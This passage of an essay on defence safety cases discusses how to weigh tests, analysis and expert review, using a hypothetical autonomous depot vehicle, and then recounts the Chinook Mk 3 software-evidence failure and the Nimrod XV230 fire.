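Issue 4 also appears to have favoured analysis over other evidence. According to Escher Technologies' *Software Development and Verification to UK Defence Standard 00-56 with Formal Methods*, Issue 4 called for analytical evidence as the primary argument. Escher sells tools for mathematical proof, so it has an interest in that reading. The paper cites clause 11.3.1.2 of Part 1 for the preference, but Part 1 has no such clause. The number would fit Part 2, which expands on Part 1 clause by clause. If the preference came from Part 2, it was advice and did not bind contractors.

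In the 2024 version of SMP12, the Ministry of Defence ranks deductive arguments first, inductive arguments second and judgmental arguments last. In a deductive argument, the conclusion is implicit in the evidence. For example, if the brakes need power to stay off, and a certain fault cuts the power, the fault applies the brakes. An inductive argument goes beyond its evidence, as when an engineer infers from 400 successful runs that the next run will succeed. A judgmental argument relies on expert testimony or on custom and practice.

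The ministry also considers evidence about the product more credible than evidence about how it was developed. A test of the vehicle's sensor therefore carries more weight than a certificate showing that its programmers followed an approved method.

In the 2023 issue of the standard, the Ministry of Defence noted that tests are "ordinarily" the preferable way to show that a system meets a safety requirement. Since a test supports an inductive argument, this seems to reverse the order in SMP12. In the same note, the Ministry added that analysis may sometimes be the only way to show that a system meets a requirement. Its example is a numerical target for how often a part fails, where an engineer can use a failure mode analysis and the manufacturer's failure rates to support the claim that the part meets it.

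Whether a test or an analysis carries more weight depends on the claim. A test is better evidence of a loaded vehicle's stopping distance on wet ground, because a calculation assumes a deceleration that only a test can confirm. Circuit analysis is better evidence that no single broken part leaves the brakes off, because a test team would have to break every part in turn and might still miss one of the ways a part can fail.

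A deductive argument also depends on its premises being true. An engineer might prove that the software applies the brakes whenever the sensor classifies something as a person. The proof could be flawless and still not protect a crouching man whom the sensor classifies as a bush. Extending the proof to cover him would require an exact definition of what a person looks like to the sensor, and engineers use machine learning because nobody can write one. The main evidence for perception, the part of the vehicle most likely to fail in a new way, therefore has to be inductive.

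A contractor that takes the ranking of arguments literally may spend most of its money on the brake circuit, where proof is possible, and produce many top-ranked arguments about the best-understood part of the machine. Another contractor could cite the preference for tests to avoid a tedious circuit analysis. The MOD could prevent both by requiring contractors to justify their choice of method separately for each claim. The 2023 standard already supports this approach, since it requires methods that suit the specific requirement.

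### Seven factors

A test can deserve more or less weight than an analysis, depending on how good each is. Weaver and colleagues proposed judging software evidence by its relevance, its coverage and its independence from other evidence, and also identified evidence that serves to reinforce other results. The MOD later funded further work at the University of York on how to apply Issue 4 to software, because the lack of guidance had caused difficulties on projects such as the Chinook Mk 3 helicopter. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues summarise the resulting interim "standard of best practice", which the team completed in August 2009. They also want the developer to justify the trustworthiness of evidence and to consider how important each claim is. The MOD requires that others be able to reconstruct a risk estimate, which adds replicability as a seventh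 factor.

A result is replicable if another team that repeats the work also gets it. Replicability guards against mistakes and wishful thinking, but a method can give the same wrong answer every time, as a simulation would if it always treated wet concrete as dry.

Trustworthiness depends on the people, tools and records behind a result. Menon and colleagues want a team to show enough of how it gathered its evidence to establish that the chain from test to report is intact. Weaver and colleagues call this backing evidence, because it shows that the direct evidence is sound. They expect almost every basic claim in a software safety case to need both direct and backing evidence.

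Scope is the part of the claim that an item of evidence can address, which is close to what Weaver and colleagues mean by relevance. An analysis of the brake circuit can address a broken wire, but no amount of extra work on it will address a sensor's failure to recognise a person.

Coverage is the proportion of the claim that the evidence examines. Weaver and colleagues give the example of software that depends on four resources, such as memory buffers. An analysis of only two of them has 50 per cent coverage. They warn that two items of evidence with 50 per cent coverage each do not necessarily add up to 100 per cent. If both examine the same two resources, the total is still 50 per cent.

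For the depot vehicle, suppose the engineers list three kinds of light (day, dusk and night), three kinds of weather (dry, rain and snow) and four postures (standing, crouching, lying and carrying a load). That makes 36 combinations. If all 400 trial runs used a standing dummy, by day or night and in dry weather or rain, they covered four of the 36, or 11 per cent. Another 400 runs in the same conditions would leave coverage at 11 per cent. The percentage also depends on the list, so if the engineers did not think of fog, they could reach 100 per cent without testing in it.

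The importance of a claim is how much of the safety argument depends on it. Menon and colleagues use the example of a voter, a component that compares the outputs of several computers and selects which one to use. Because the other computers' errors all pass through the voter, claims about it need stronger support than claims about any one computer. The contractor should state the importance of each claim. Otherwise a reader may mistake a lot of evidence about a minor claim for a strong safety case.

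Two items of evidence are independent to the extent that they could be wrong for different reasons. If they are not independent, an assessor may count the same information twice. For example, if a simulation was adjusted until it matched the field trials, its agreement with them is no further evidence that the trials were right.

Reinforcement is evidence that lets an engineer extend a result beyond what it directly shows. Weaver and colleagues give the example of historical safety data from systems in service. Four hundred successful test runs of a brake unit might support a modest claim about it, and ten years of good service in lorries might support a more ambitious one. A novel system usually lacks this kind of evidence. Its maker can have direct test results and excellent records of how it obtained them, but have nothing to justify extending them to a much more demanding claim.

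### Four kinds of evidence for one claim

Suppose the vehicle's maker offers four items to support the claim that it stops before it hits a person in its path:

- a fault tree of the brake circuit
- a simulation of 100,000 approaches covering all 36 combinations, with a model of the sensor tuned to recordings from the field trials
- the 400 field runs at a standing dummy
- a one-day review by six specialists, who read the results of the simulation and the trials

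| Factor | Fault tree | Simulation | Field trials | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicability | High, given the same circuit diagram | Almost perfect | Fair, since light and weather vary | Low, since another panel may disagree |
| Trustworthiness | Depends on whether the diagram matches the vehicle as built | Depends on the sensor model | High if the records include every run | Depends on the panel's experience of learned sensors |
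| Scope | Broken parts only | Whole claim, but for a modelled vehicle | Whole claim, for the real vehicle | Whole claim, including hazards missing from the list |
| Coverage | Every part of the brake circuit | 36 of 36 combinations | 4 of 36 combinations | Whatever the panel thinks of |
| Importance of what it supports | High, since no other item examines the circuit closely | High for the 32 combinations without trials | High, since the sensor's performance is the least certain part | Low as proof, high for finding gaps |
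| Independence | High | Low, because of the tuning | High | Low, because the panel read the other results |
| Reinforcement | Some, from the brake unit's record in lorries | None from past use | None from past use | Some, if the panel has run similar machines |

No item is best on every factor. The simulation looks strongest on replicability and coverage, which are the easiest factors to put in a sales presentation. But its results for people lying in snow come from a sensor model that the maker tuned to recordings of a dummy standing in rain. Nobody has checked whether the model works for the other 32 combinations.

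The field trials deserve the most weight for the claim as a whole because they are the only item that involves the real sensor and a human shape, but they support it for only a ninth of the listed combinations. If the maker has money for one more piece of work, a few dozen field runs with crouching and lying dummies would add more than another million simulated approaches. The field runs would cover more of the combinations and test whether the simulation can predict results outside the conditions it was tuned to.

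The expert review is useful mainly because one of the six specialists might ask a question nobody else has thought of. Their approval adds little to the three other pieces of evidence in the vehicle's favour. The maker could learn more from the panel by asking it to list ways the vehicle might fail before showing it any results.

### One contrary result

On the 401st run, the vehicle hit the dummy. According to the log, the sensor detected the dummy only 5 metres away. The vehicle needs 6.7 metres to stop, so it was still moving at about 3.2 metres per second on impact.

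How much a miss matters depends partly on how the maker worded the claim. If the claim is that the sensor notices *every* standing person at 15 metres, one genuine miss refutes it, even alongside 400 successes. If the claim is that the sensor misses no more than one person in a hundred, a single miss in 401 runs is compatible with it. A contractor could be tempted to change the first claim into the second after the accident. It may do so honestly, but then it has to check whether the rest of the safety case still works with a sensor that sometimes misses people.

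Under Issue 4, when data from use might refute the safety case, the Ministry of Defence required an analysis "to determine the true situation", followed by remedial action if the data did refute it. The contractor therefore could not simply average the 401st result in with the others. Suppose the analysis finds that the dummy wore a bright orange marker on the first 400 runs, which the trial team used to measure distances, and that the marker had fallen off on the 401st. The team tries again without the marker, and the sensor detects the dummy late again because it had learned to detect orange.

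All 400 successful runs used a dummy wearing orange markers, which soldiers don't wear, so the runs are evidence only about people who do. The simulation loses its value too, because the maker tuned its sensor model to recordings of the same dummy. The experts' favourable opinion is also weaker, since it rested largely on those two sets of results. If the safety case separately claims that the vehicle slows down when passing someone, and the team tested this with the same dummy, that claim has also lost its support, although no run has contradicted it. Only the fault tree and the brake tests are unaffected, and neither can show that the sensor detects people.

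An assessor therefore needs to know where each item of evidence came from. Before the accident, the maker seemed to have three separate reasons to trust the sensor, but all three relied on the same trial recordings. A diagram that traced every claim to its original data would have shown this in advance. In SMP12, the Ministry of Defence goes further and has project teams question the validity of the whole safety case when new evidence undermines an argument they had accepted.

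The contractor could also have used the missing marker as an excuse to discard the run, by calling it a fault in the trial. Some contrary results do come from faulty trials, so a rule against ever discarding one would be wrong. A fairer rule is to examine successes as closely as failures. If the contractor doubts the 401st run because the marker was missing, it should also doubt the other 400, in which the marker was present.

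### Which gaps may remain

Menon and colleagues define *assurance* as justifiable confidence in a claim, and an *assurance deficit* as a lack of information that reduces this confidence. They consider such deficits almost inevitable in software, because more information might bear on its safety than anyone could collect. The developer should therefore identify the deficits and either resolve them or explain why they are acceptable.

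In one method for judging a gap in the evidence, the developer asks how important the claim is to the whole safety argument, and then how much the missing information affects confidence in that claim. The developer uses the answers to place the gap in one of three categories, modelled on the treatment of risk under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). A gap is intolerable if its potential effect is so large that nothing could justify leaving it open. It is broadly acceptable, and needs no more work, if its effect is negligible. A gap between these two is tolerable only if the cost of closing it is out of proportion to the effect of leaving it open.

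The lack of snow testing for the depot vehicle could fall into any of these categories. In a depot where it snows five days a year, the unit might park the vehicle on those days, and the gap would hardly matter. At a base in northern Norway, the vehicle would either have to stand idle for months or run without evidence that it can detect people in snow. Menon and colleagues argue more generally that the same type of gap may be acceptable in one system and intolerable in another. A contractor therefore can't reuse a list of acceptable gaps from its last project.

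The stated aim is to make a case "as confident as reasonably practicable", or ACARP. The phrase copies ALARP, but the stated test is slightly weaker. It allows a gap to stay open if the cost of closing it is out of proportion to the benefit, whereas ALARP requires the cost to be *grossly* out of proportion. The difference may not be intentional, but a contractor who wanted to skip an expensive trial would notice it.

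Estimating the effect of a gap is hard because it requires some idea of what the missing information would show. Menon and colleagues point out that any gap may conceal counter-evidence, and they suggest using experience from similar projects to judge how bad it might be. For example, if other vehicles have failed to detect people in snow, the developer should treat a lack of snow trials as serious. A novel system has few similar projects to learn from. If those projects have reported no problems, that may only mean nobody has looked, so it would be wrong to treat an unexplored gap as minor.

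Under the York guidance, a project that cannot justify or close a gap by the planned route enters a "containment" phase. Managers can add new safety work, repeat earlier steps, or rely on protection elsewhere in the system. If none of these is enough, they stop and consider changing the circumstances in which the software operates. For example, suppose new trials of the depot vehicle, without the orange marker, show that the sensor reliably detects people at 5 metres but not at 15. If the maker halved the vehicle's speed to 2.5 metres per second, the vehicle would stop in about 2.3 metres, within that 5-metre range, and the safety argument would be much stronger.

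### Putting a number on confidence

Some engineers would like to express confidence in a safety claim as a probability, which is different from the probability of an accident. For example, an engineer might be 96 per cent confident that a sensor misses no more than one pedestrian in a thousand. The 96 per cent describes how well the evidence supports the claimed miss rate.

A simple version of the calculation uses Bayes' rule. Suppose an assessor thinks the claim about the sensor has a 50 per cent chance of being true before she sees any evidence. She estimates that a trial campaign would produce a clean result 95 per cent of the time if the claim is true, and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, and raises her confidence to 83 per cent. If a simulation with the same two probabilities also produces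 a clean result, the odds rise to 4.75 × 4.75, or about 22.6 to 1, which corresponds to 96 per cent confidence.

The second step is valid only if the simulation is independent of the trials. If the simulation repeats what the trials showed, her confidence should stay at 83 per cent. Updating again would count the same evidence twice and wrongly cut her remaining doubt from 17 per cent to 4 per cent.

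The inputs to this calculation are guesses. If the assessor thinks a defective sensor would pass a trial campaign 40 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent, two clean and independent results raise her confidence to only 85 per cent. Nobody has a record of how often defective sensors of this kind pass such campaigns, so she cannot tell which guess is right. Using numbers still has an advantage, because an assessor who simply declares the evidence "sufficient" makes the same guesses without writing them down. But the uncertainty in those guesses is a reason to show a range of answers instead of a single figure.

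Combining many claims is harder still. Suppose a safety case depends on fifty claims, all of which must be true, and the assessor is 99 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are unrelated, her confidence in the whole case is about 61 per cent. If one hidden mistake would make all fifty claims false together, it could be as high as 99 per cent. If no two claims could be false together, it could be as low as 50 per cent. Her confidence in the whole case depends almost entirely on how the doubts are related, which is usually what she knows least about.

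Some shortcuts for combining confidence scores, such as averaging, give absurd results. An assessor might be 30 per cent confident that the vehicle detects people, 99 per cent confident in its brakes and 99 per cent confident in its response to a power failure. The average is 76 per cent, but the vehicle is safe only if all three claims are true, so her confidence in its safety cannot be higher than 30 per cent. A more sophisticated model would avoid this mistake but would need more guesses about how the claims are related.

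Such numbers are also hard to check. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 70 per cent chance. Checking a method that produces 96 per cent confidence would require following many claims with that rating to see whether about one in 25 are false. Military systems are few and differ widely, and a false claim may stay hidden for years because the circumstances that would expose it have not arisen.

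Menon and colleagues accept that a developer could in theory run a formal cost-benefit calculation to decide whether to close a gap, but think a qualitative judgement will often be more useful. Weaver and colleagues are similarly cautious about proving software failure rates with numbers, because software failures are systematic. The same fault appears whenever the same conditions occur, unlike the random wear of a brake pad.

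For a system with no operating record, the best reason to do the calculation is that it shows which assumptions matter. If the assessor's answer rises from 83 to 96 per cent when she assumes the simulation is independent of the trials, she knows to investigate whether it is. This is useful even if she then discards the percentages. The calculation is weakest as a pass mark, such as a rule that the ministry will accept any case above 95 per cent. A contractor at 83 per cent could then pass by running a simulation based on its own trials and calling it independent.

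## Chinook Mk 3: helicopters bought without the software evidence

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) bought eight Chinook Mk 3 helicopters without the evidence for their cockpit software, so it had none to assess. Boeing delivered all eight by December 2001, but they were still in storage in 2008.

### What the MOD ordered

In July 1995 the MOD decided that eight of the 14 Chinooks it was buying should have longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation, for special forces. The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) gives the original price as £259 million and the planned in-service date as November 1998.

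The new displays turned out not to fit the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force had Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the MOD could not afford one and settled for a hybrid of digital displays and some of the older analogue equipment. Nobody else flew a Chinook with this cockpit, which needed software to work.

The MOD expected to base the safety case on similarity to the Dutch avionics (the aircraft's electronics), so the contract did not require anyone to analyse the software's code and documentation against British defence standards. The parts resembled the Dutch ones, but the combination was new. A display that had worked perfectly in Dutch service might behave differently when it received data from an older British instrument.

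Boeing met the contract and in some respects exceeded it, but the MOD could not demonstrate that the flight instruments met its own standards. It therefore limited the helicopters to flying above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and only where the pilot could fly by looking outside. These limits made sense for safety, because a false altitude reading does little harm to a pilot who never relies on it. However, they meant the helicopters could be used only for limited flight trials.

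### Unsafe, or impossible to show safe

The auditors reported that there was too little evidence that the software met the standards. They did not report a dangerous fault, and even flawless software can lack the evidence needed to show that it is safe.

In 1993 a contractor, EDS-Scicon, assessed the engine control software of an earlier Chinook, the Mk 2. According to Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods*, EDS-Scicon examined less than 20 per cent of the code, found 485 anomalies and abandoned the work. Anomalies are not necessarily dangerous, but these were at least possible counter-evidence. The RAF still approved the engine software for service a few months later, whereas the Mk 3 stayed on the ground although the auditors cited no comparable list of faults.

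The two statements have the same effect for the person deciding whether an aircraft may fly. That person has to be able to defend the claim that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, and cannot do so by pointing to an absence of known faults if nobody has been able to look for them. Allowing an aircraft to fly until someone finds a fault would also reward suppliers for keeping their code secret.

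Keeping the helicopters on the ground was also dangerous. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Report on MoD’s Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), British troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters and had to make more dangerous journeys by road. For special operations they used Mk 2 Chinooks with bolt-on night equipment, which made the aircraft harder to fly. The MOD knew that this equipment was a key safety risk and accepted the risk because the missions mattered.

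The Ministry of Defence could have accepted the Mk 3's risk on the same grounds, but only by comparing it with the danger on the roads. Pilots could describe the extra work the night equipment caused them, but nobody knew how often the Mk 3's displays would fail dangerously. Once every thousand hours and once every million hours were both guesses, and the Dutch record narrowed the range only for the parts the two cockpits shared. The danger on the roads was a strong reason to settle the question quickly, but it was not evidence that the displays were safe.

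If permission is refused because software has not been shown to be safe, the remedy may only be more evidence, if anyone can obtain it, whereas unsafe software has to be changed.

### What tests could have settled

Programmers write software as readable source code, which a compiler turns into the machine instructions that go into the aircraft. A buyer who receives only the aircraft gets only those instructions, which are hard to read. Static analysis, the examination of code without running it, normally starts from the source code. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) reproduces a September 1993 memo in which the MOD's test establishment at Boscombe Down called static analysis of code and documentation its normal procedure for safety-critical software. The MOD's specialists therefore expected this kind of evidence nearly two years before the decision to build the Mk 3.

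Suppose a display program counts time in tenths of a second and stores the count in 16 bits. The count returns to zero after 65,536 steps, or about 1 hour 49 minutes. If the altitude reading freezes at that moment, a hundred ninety-minute test flights would not reveal the fault, but someone reading the source code could find it in an afternoon.

The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. A program with thirty on-off inputs has more than a billion input combinations, which would take 34 years to test at one a second. If the source code shows that the altitude reading depends on only eight of the thirty, 256 tests cover every relevant combination, provided the program does not also react to the order in which the inputs arrive. Testers still have to run those tests, but they can use the code to judge how much each one proves.

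An analyst can't always tell from the code whether a program does what its designers intended. If a display holds the last altitude for ten seconds after a sensor fails, for example, the analyst needs the design records to tell whether that was deliberate or an oversight. The development history shows which faults the developers knew about and left in, and whether the analyst has the version of the source code that produced the aircraft's software.

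Testing alone could still have shown whether the displays were readable at night, agreed with independent instruments in ordinary flight, and coped when a sensor lost power. It could also have revealed faults in the software, but even a long run of passed tests could not have ruled out a rare fault, which might have appeared while a pilot was flying in cloud and relying on the displays.

The source code might not have been enough either. By 2004 one of the main avionics contractors had indicated that it would allow access to some software data, but the National Audit Office warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive, and might fail because the older software did not suit the available techniques. Edward Leigh, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, blamed the "appalling decision" to buy the aircraft without securing the source code. His criticism is largely fair, but early access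 would have helped mainly by letting the MOD discover that the software was hard to analyse while there was still time to choose a different cockpit.

### Nine years from delivery to service

In 2004 the auditors expected that the helicopters would need another £127 million and enter service in mid-2007. In June 2004 the MOD chose a project called Fix to Field, which would have made the Mk 3 airworthy and fit for special operations. Negotiations over its price and scope dragged on. In March 2007, with more troops going to Afghanistan, the MOD cancelled it in favour of Reversion, which would turn the eight aircraft into ordinary support helicopters close to the Mk 2 standard. Flight International reported that Fix to Field would have cost £85 million more. The MOD expected Reversion to deliver the aircraft two years sooner.

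The MOD decided on Reversion in principle without consulting Boeing, and the estimated cost later rose by 70 per cent. All eight aircraft reached front-line units before the end of 2010, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Public Accounts Committee Recommendations*. That was nine years after delivery and twelve years after the date first planned. The MPs expected the total cost to exceed £422 million, or more than £50 million per helicopter.

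By reverting the Mk 3s, the MOD changed the helicopters to fit the evidence it could get. Six Chinooks from the same order, built to the Mk 2a standard, had flown satisfactorily since delivery, so a converted Mk 3 could draw on their record. The hybrid cockpit had no such record. The depot vehicle lacks a similar fallback, because if nobody can show that its vision software detects people, the nearest equivalent with a good record is a lorry driven by a soldier.

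### Evidence as part of the purchase

Army Technology, a trade website, reported that Boeing refused to hand over the code. The official reports blamed the MOD for failing to ask for it in the contract. A supplier can refuse for ordinary commercial reasons. A rival might copy the code, or parts of it might belong to another company that has not agreed to share them. Export law can also prevent a willing supplier from sending code abroad.

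The buyer has much more bargaining power before signing the contract, when rival bids show roughly what the evidence costs. Afterwards, only one company can supply it, and that company knows the buyer's new equipment is standing idle. The company may also have lost the records or the staff who understood them.

So a promise to "support the safety case" is too weak. The contract needs to specify each item of evidence, the software version it describes, its delivery date and who may read it, including any independent auditor. Bidders need to price those items, and part of the payment should depend on their delivery. The MOD had accepted all eight Mk 3s by December 2001 because they met the contract, under which a helicopter could be complete without software evidence. It would also help to have specialists analyse a sample of the code before the contract is signed, since they might find, as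 with the Chinook, that the code is hard to analyse.

The MOD promised Parliament in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes on the Fourth to the Sixth* (2009), which include the government's reply to the MPs, that it would place no contract until it had arranged access to essential source code or until "appropriate alternative safety assurance processes have been identified". It would also count a refusal of access against a bidder. The MOD said the Chinook problems would not occur under its current practices. That was too confident, because in the 1990s it had already identified an alternative, the argument from similarity to the Dutch aircraft, and that argument was wrong. The promise would prevent a repeat only if someone tested the alternative before the contract was signed.

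The MOD's latest Chinook purchase still depends on information from abroad, but this time the MOD identified the dependence before the aircraft arrived. It is buying the H-47(ER), an extended-range version, through the US government. The Ministry of Defence (2022) told MPs that Boeing would complete the baseline certificate of design before the aircraft went through British military certification. After a government report identified certification as a risk, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2025) said in *Chinook Helicopters*, a written answer to Parliament, that the schedule depended on the two countries sharing information on time. He reported significant progress, with flight trials due in 2027.

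### A framework for software suppliers

In 2012 Hawkins and Kelly, two York researchers, proposed a way to tell suppliers what evidence to provide without dictating their methods. *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* addresses large defence projects that combine new and existing software from many companies. BAE Systems funded the work. Hawkins and Kelly report that suppliers on earlier projects often claimed to have written "safe software" without understanding how the software could contribute to an accident, and the company assembling the system had to do expensive extra work.

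Their framework therefore starts with a duty on that company. It must tell each supplier how the software could contribute to a hazard, and how critical the contribution is on a scale of four levels from low to critical. For the Chinook, one hazard would be flying into a hillside in cloud because a display shows too great an altitude. The supplier then has to demonstrate five things:

1. The safety requirements deal with the hazard. "Blank the display within a second if altitude data stops" might be one.
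2. The software meets those requirements.
3. The requirements keep their meaning as designers divide them among smaller parts of the program.
4. The supplier has looked for hazardous ways in which the software could fail and has dealt with them.
5. Programming has introduced no dangerous errors, such as an attempt to divide by zero.

These five principles apply to all software that can contribute to a hazard, but the confidence required varies. At the second-highest level, the supplier must take all reasonably practicable steps to demonstrate each point. At the lowest, some uncertainty may remain as long as nobody expects it to cause a breach of the safety requirements in normal operation. How independent the checker must be also varies, from a separate organisation for critical software down to a separate person.

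The top level requires "absolute assurance" with no uncertainty, which looks unattainable. The York guidance, which Hawkins had earlier helped to write, treats gaps in software evidence as almost inevitable. A supplier faced with such a standard might argue for a lower rating instead of looking for better evidence.

For existing software, the supplier must compare its evidence with the criteria and identify the gaps. Hawkins and Kelly leave the methods of filling those gaps to other work. The framework could not have made old code easier to analyse, but it might have exposed the Chinook problem early, because it includes a warning that field experience may come from a different environment or use, as the Dutch experience did.

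### Buying a component that learned from examples

A learned component's source code reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on the numbers set during training. If the army bought the depot vehicle's vision software from an outside firm, a contract that secured only the source code could leave the army almost as badly informed as the MOD was about the Chinook, so it would need to ask for other items.

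| What the firm delivers | What the army could check | What it still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of test results | Whether the claimed performance is good enough | How the firm chose its tests |
| Every test image, with its result | Which postures, weather and light the tests covered | Whether the software had trained on the same images |
| A fixed copy of the trained model | How it performs on images the firm has never seen | Why it fails, and so where else it might |
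| Training images and labels | What is missing from them, and whether test images are among them | How well the model copes with what is missing |
| Training program, settings and records | Whether retraining produces similar results | Whether every version shares a hidden weakness |

A fixed copy of the model is probably the most useful item, because the army can test it on soldiers in its own uniforms and yards, without relying on the firm's choice of images. Internet access to a model on the firm's computers is much less useful, since the firm could change the model after the tests. Testing a copy might still not have exposed the orange marker if the army had used the same marked dummy. The training images could have exposed it if an inspector had noticed that most of the people in them wore orange.

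Sometimes the firm cannot supply the evidence, whatever the army pays or the contract requires. It may have adapted another company's general-purpose model without ever having the original training images, or it may have promised the people in its images not to pass them on. The army could then choose another supplier, pay for its own large set of test images, or rely less on the component.

For example, a simple radar could stop the vehicle for any solid object in its path, whether or not the vision software recognises a person. Hawkins and Kelly consider such backup equipment when they rate how critical software is, so the vision software might need less evidence. The radar would need convincing evidence of its own, including that it detects someone lying down. The army would have to decide on the radar before signing the contract, while the maker could still design the brakes around it.

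## Nimrod XV230: thirty years of flying taken as proof of safety

While the eight Chinooks sat in storage, the Royal Air Force was flying Nimrods, which almost everyone involved assumed were safe. The Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft based on the Comet airliner, had been in service since 1969 and had a completed safety case by 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

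Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a safety case prepared with proper care would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. Parallel Project Training reprinted the review's executive summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

### A fire with nothing broken

Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. The Military Aviation Authority describes how fuel could escape through a relief valve on one tank, run back along the outside of the fuselage, seep in again through joints and reach a compartment containing a very hot air duct. Haddon-Cave (2017) later said the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because they could not reach that part of the aircraft.

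The valve and the duct were working as designed. The Authority considers it "at least as likely as not" that no part of the aircraft failed. An engineer who asked how each part might break could therefore have failed to foresee the accident.

The source of the fuel remains somewhat uncertain. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so investigators relied on photographs and recording equipment. The second most likely source was a leaking pipe coupling. Haddon-Cave had no doubt, however, that the duct ignited the fuel.

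### Three changes in twenty years

The danger came from three design decisions about ten years apart. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another so the crew could restart an engine in flight. According to JPT's *Risk management*, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a compartment, where fuel could pool. In about 1979 British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to the duct, which then stayed hot for much of a flight. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, which gave fuel another way to escape.

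When work on the safety case began in 2001, the Nimrod had been flying for more than thirty years, but for only about twelve with all three features. Only some of the flying in those twelve years was relevant, because fuel could overflow in this way only on flights that included refuelling. If one flight in ten did (an invented figure), little more than one year's worth of flying could have exposed the problem.

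### How the hazards were assessed

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, puts the cost at more than £400,000 over nearly four years. The Military Aviation Authority lists several claims in the finished case that were wrong:

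| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A system in the compartment would detect and put out a fire | The compartment had no such system |
| The duct was in use only while engines were starting | The duct was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
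| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

A mechanic could have corrected the first and third errors by looking inside the compartment, and any crew member who used the air conditioning could have corrected the second. But the Authority repeats Haddon-Cave's finding that operators at the Nimrod's home base, RAF Kinloss, did not know the safety case existed. The full safety case could be accessed from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

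BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was in both. The company had therefore listed the hazard that probably destroyed XV230 but had not properly assessed it.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the work. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ then signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not check the reports carefully and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

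The team then had to judge the remaining risks itself, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. A higher grade would have required further action.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. To people who believed this, the safety case only had to record that the aircraft was safe, so an open hazard would look like unfinished paperwork and a wrong claim about a fire extinguisher like a clerical error. They had little reason to get the analysis right, because it could no longer change their minds about the aircraft.

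Thirty years of service is good evidence against dangers that would have appeared often, such as a wing that cracks every few thousand hours. It is much weaker evidence against a fire that requires fuel to escape, reach one compartment and touch an exposed part of a hot duct. An aircraft with that flaw can fly for decades before all the conditions coincide. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes a similar point in Haddon-Cave's report, that the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha platform could both have looked safe the day before their disasters to anyone who judged them only by past incidents.

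The Nimrod's record also included accidents and equipment failures. The RAF had already lost at least three of the aircraft, one of which ditched after a fire the crew could not put out. In November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, a hot-air duct connected to the air-conditioning unit burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

The fuel leaks were an even plainer warning. The safety case cited "in-service data" for its claim that leaks were improbable, although the service records contradicted it. Suppose the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year. At one leak per million hours, the RAF would have expected one leak a century, when in 1988 it had 30 in a single year. The estimate may have been meant for each coupling separately, but even with 300 couplings on every aircraft it would predict only three leaks a year. (The flying hours and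 the number of couplings are invented, but no plausible figures would close the gap.)

People had grown used to the leaks because none had yet caused a disaster. Haddon-Cave called this "the normalization of deviance" in a 2013 speech (*“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary). Each harmless leak could mean that leaks didn't matter, or only that the fuel hadn't reached anything hot that time. Someone has to find out where the fuel went to tell which is true, because a count of accidents can't distinguish the two.

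A team of RAF inspectors had also warned in 1998 that low manning and declining experience threatened the safety of the fleet. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's report, says officials dismissed their concerns as "crew-room level, emotive comment". The project team was under pressure because its parent organisation had to cut its costs by a fifth in five years while the aircraft flew more missions over Afghanistan and Iraq. Haddon-Cave treated this pressure as a significant cause of the accident. It probably also made the team more willing to believe the Nimrod was safe, since an overworked team could then justify spending its time elsewhere.

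*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* cites the Nimrod to support the view that safety cases are crucial but work only when people use them effectively. Haddon-Cave's claim that a good safety case would have saved XV230 cannot be proved, but it is plausible because H73 was already on the list and the facts needed to assess it were available at RAF Kinloss. The accident also supports the conclusion that a bad safety case can be worse than none, since an engineer who read that the compartment had a fire extinguisher would have had less reason to worry about a fire there.

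### One owner and one argument

The MOD accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, as Haddon-Cave acknowledged in December 2009. It set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator and made named duty holders personally answerable for risks to life. Haddon-Cave also wanted the MOD to write safety cases in-house and rename them "Risk Cases", so that people would look for dangers instead of arguing that there were none, but the term "safety case" remained in use.

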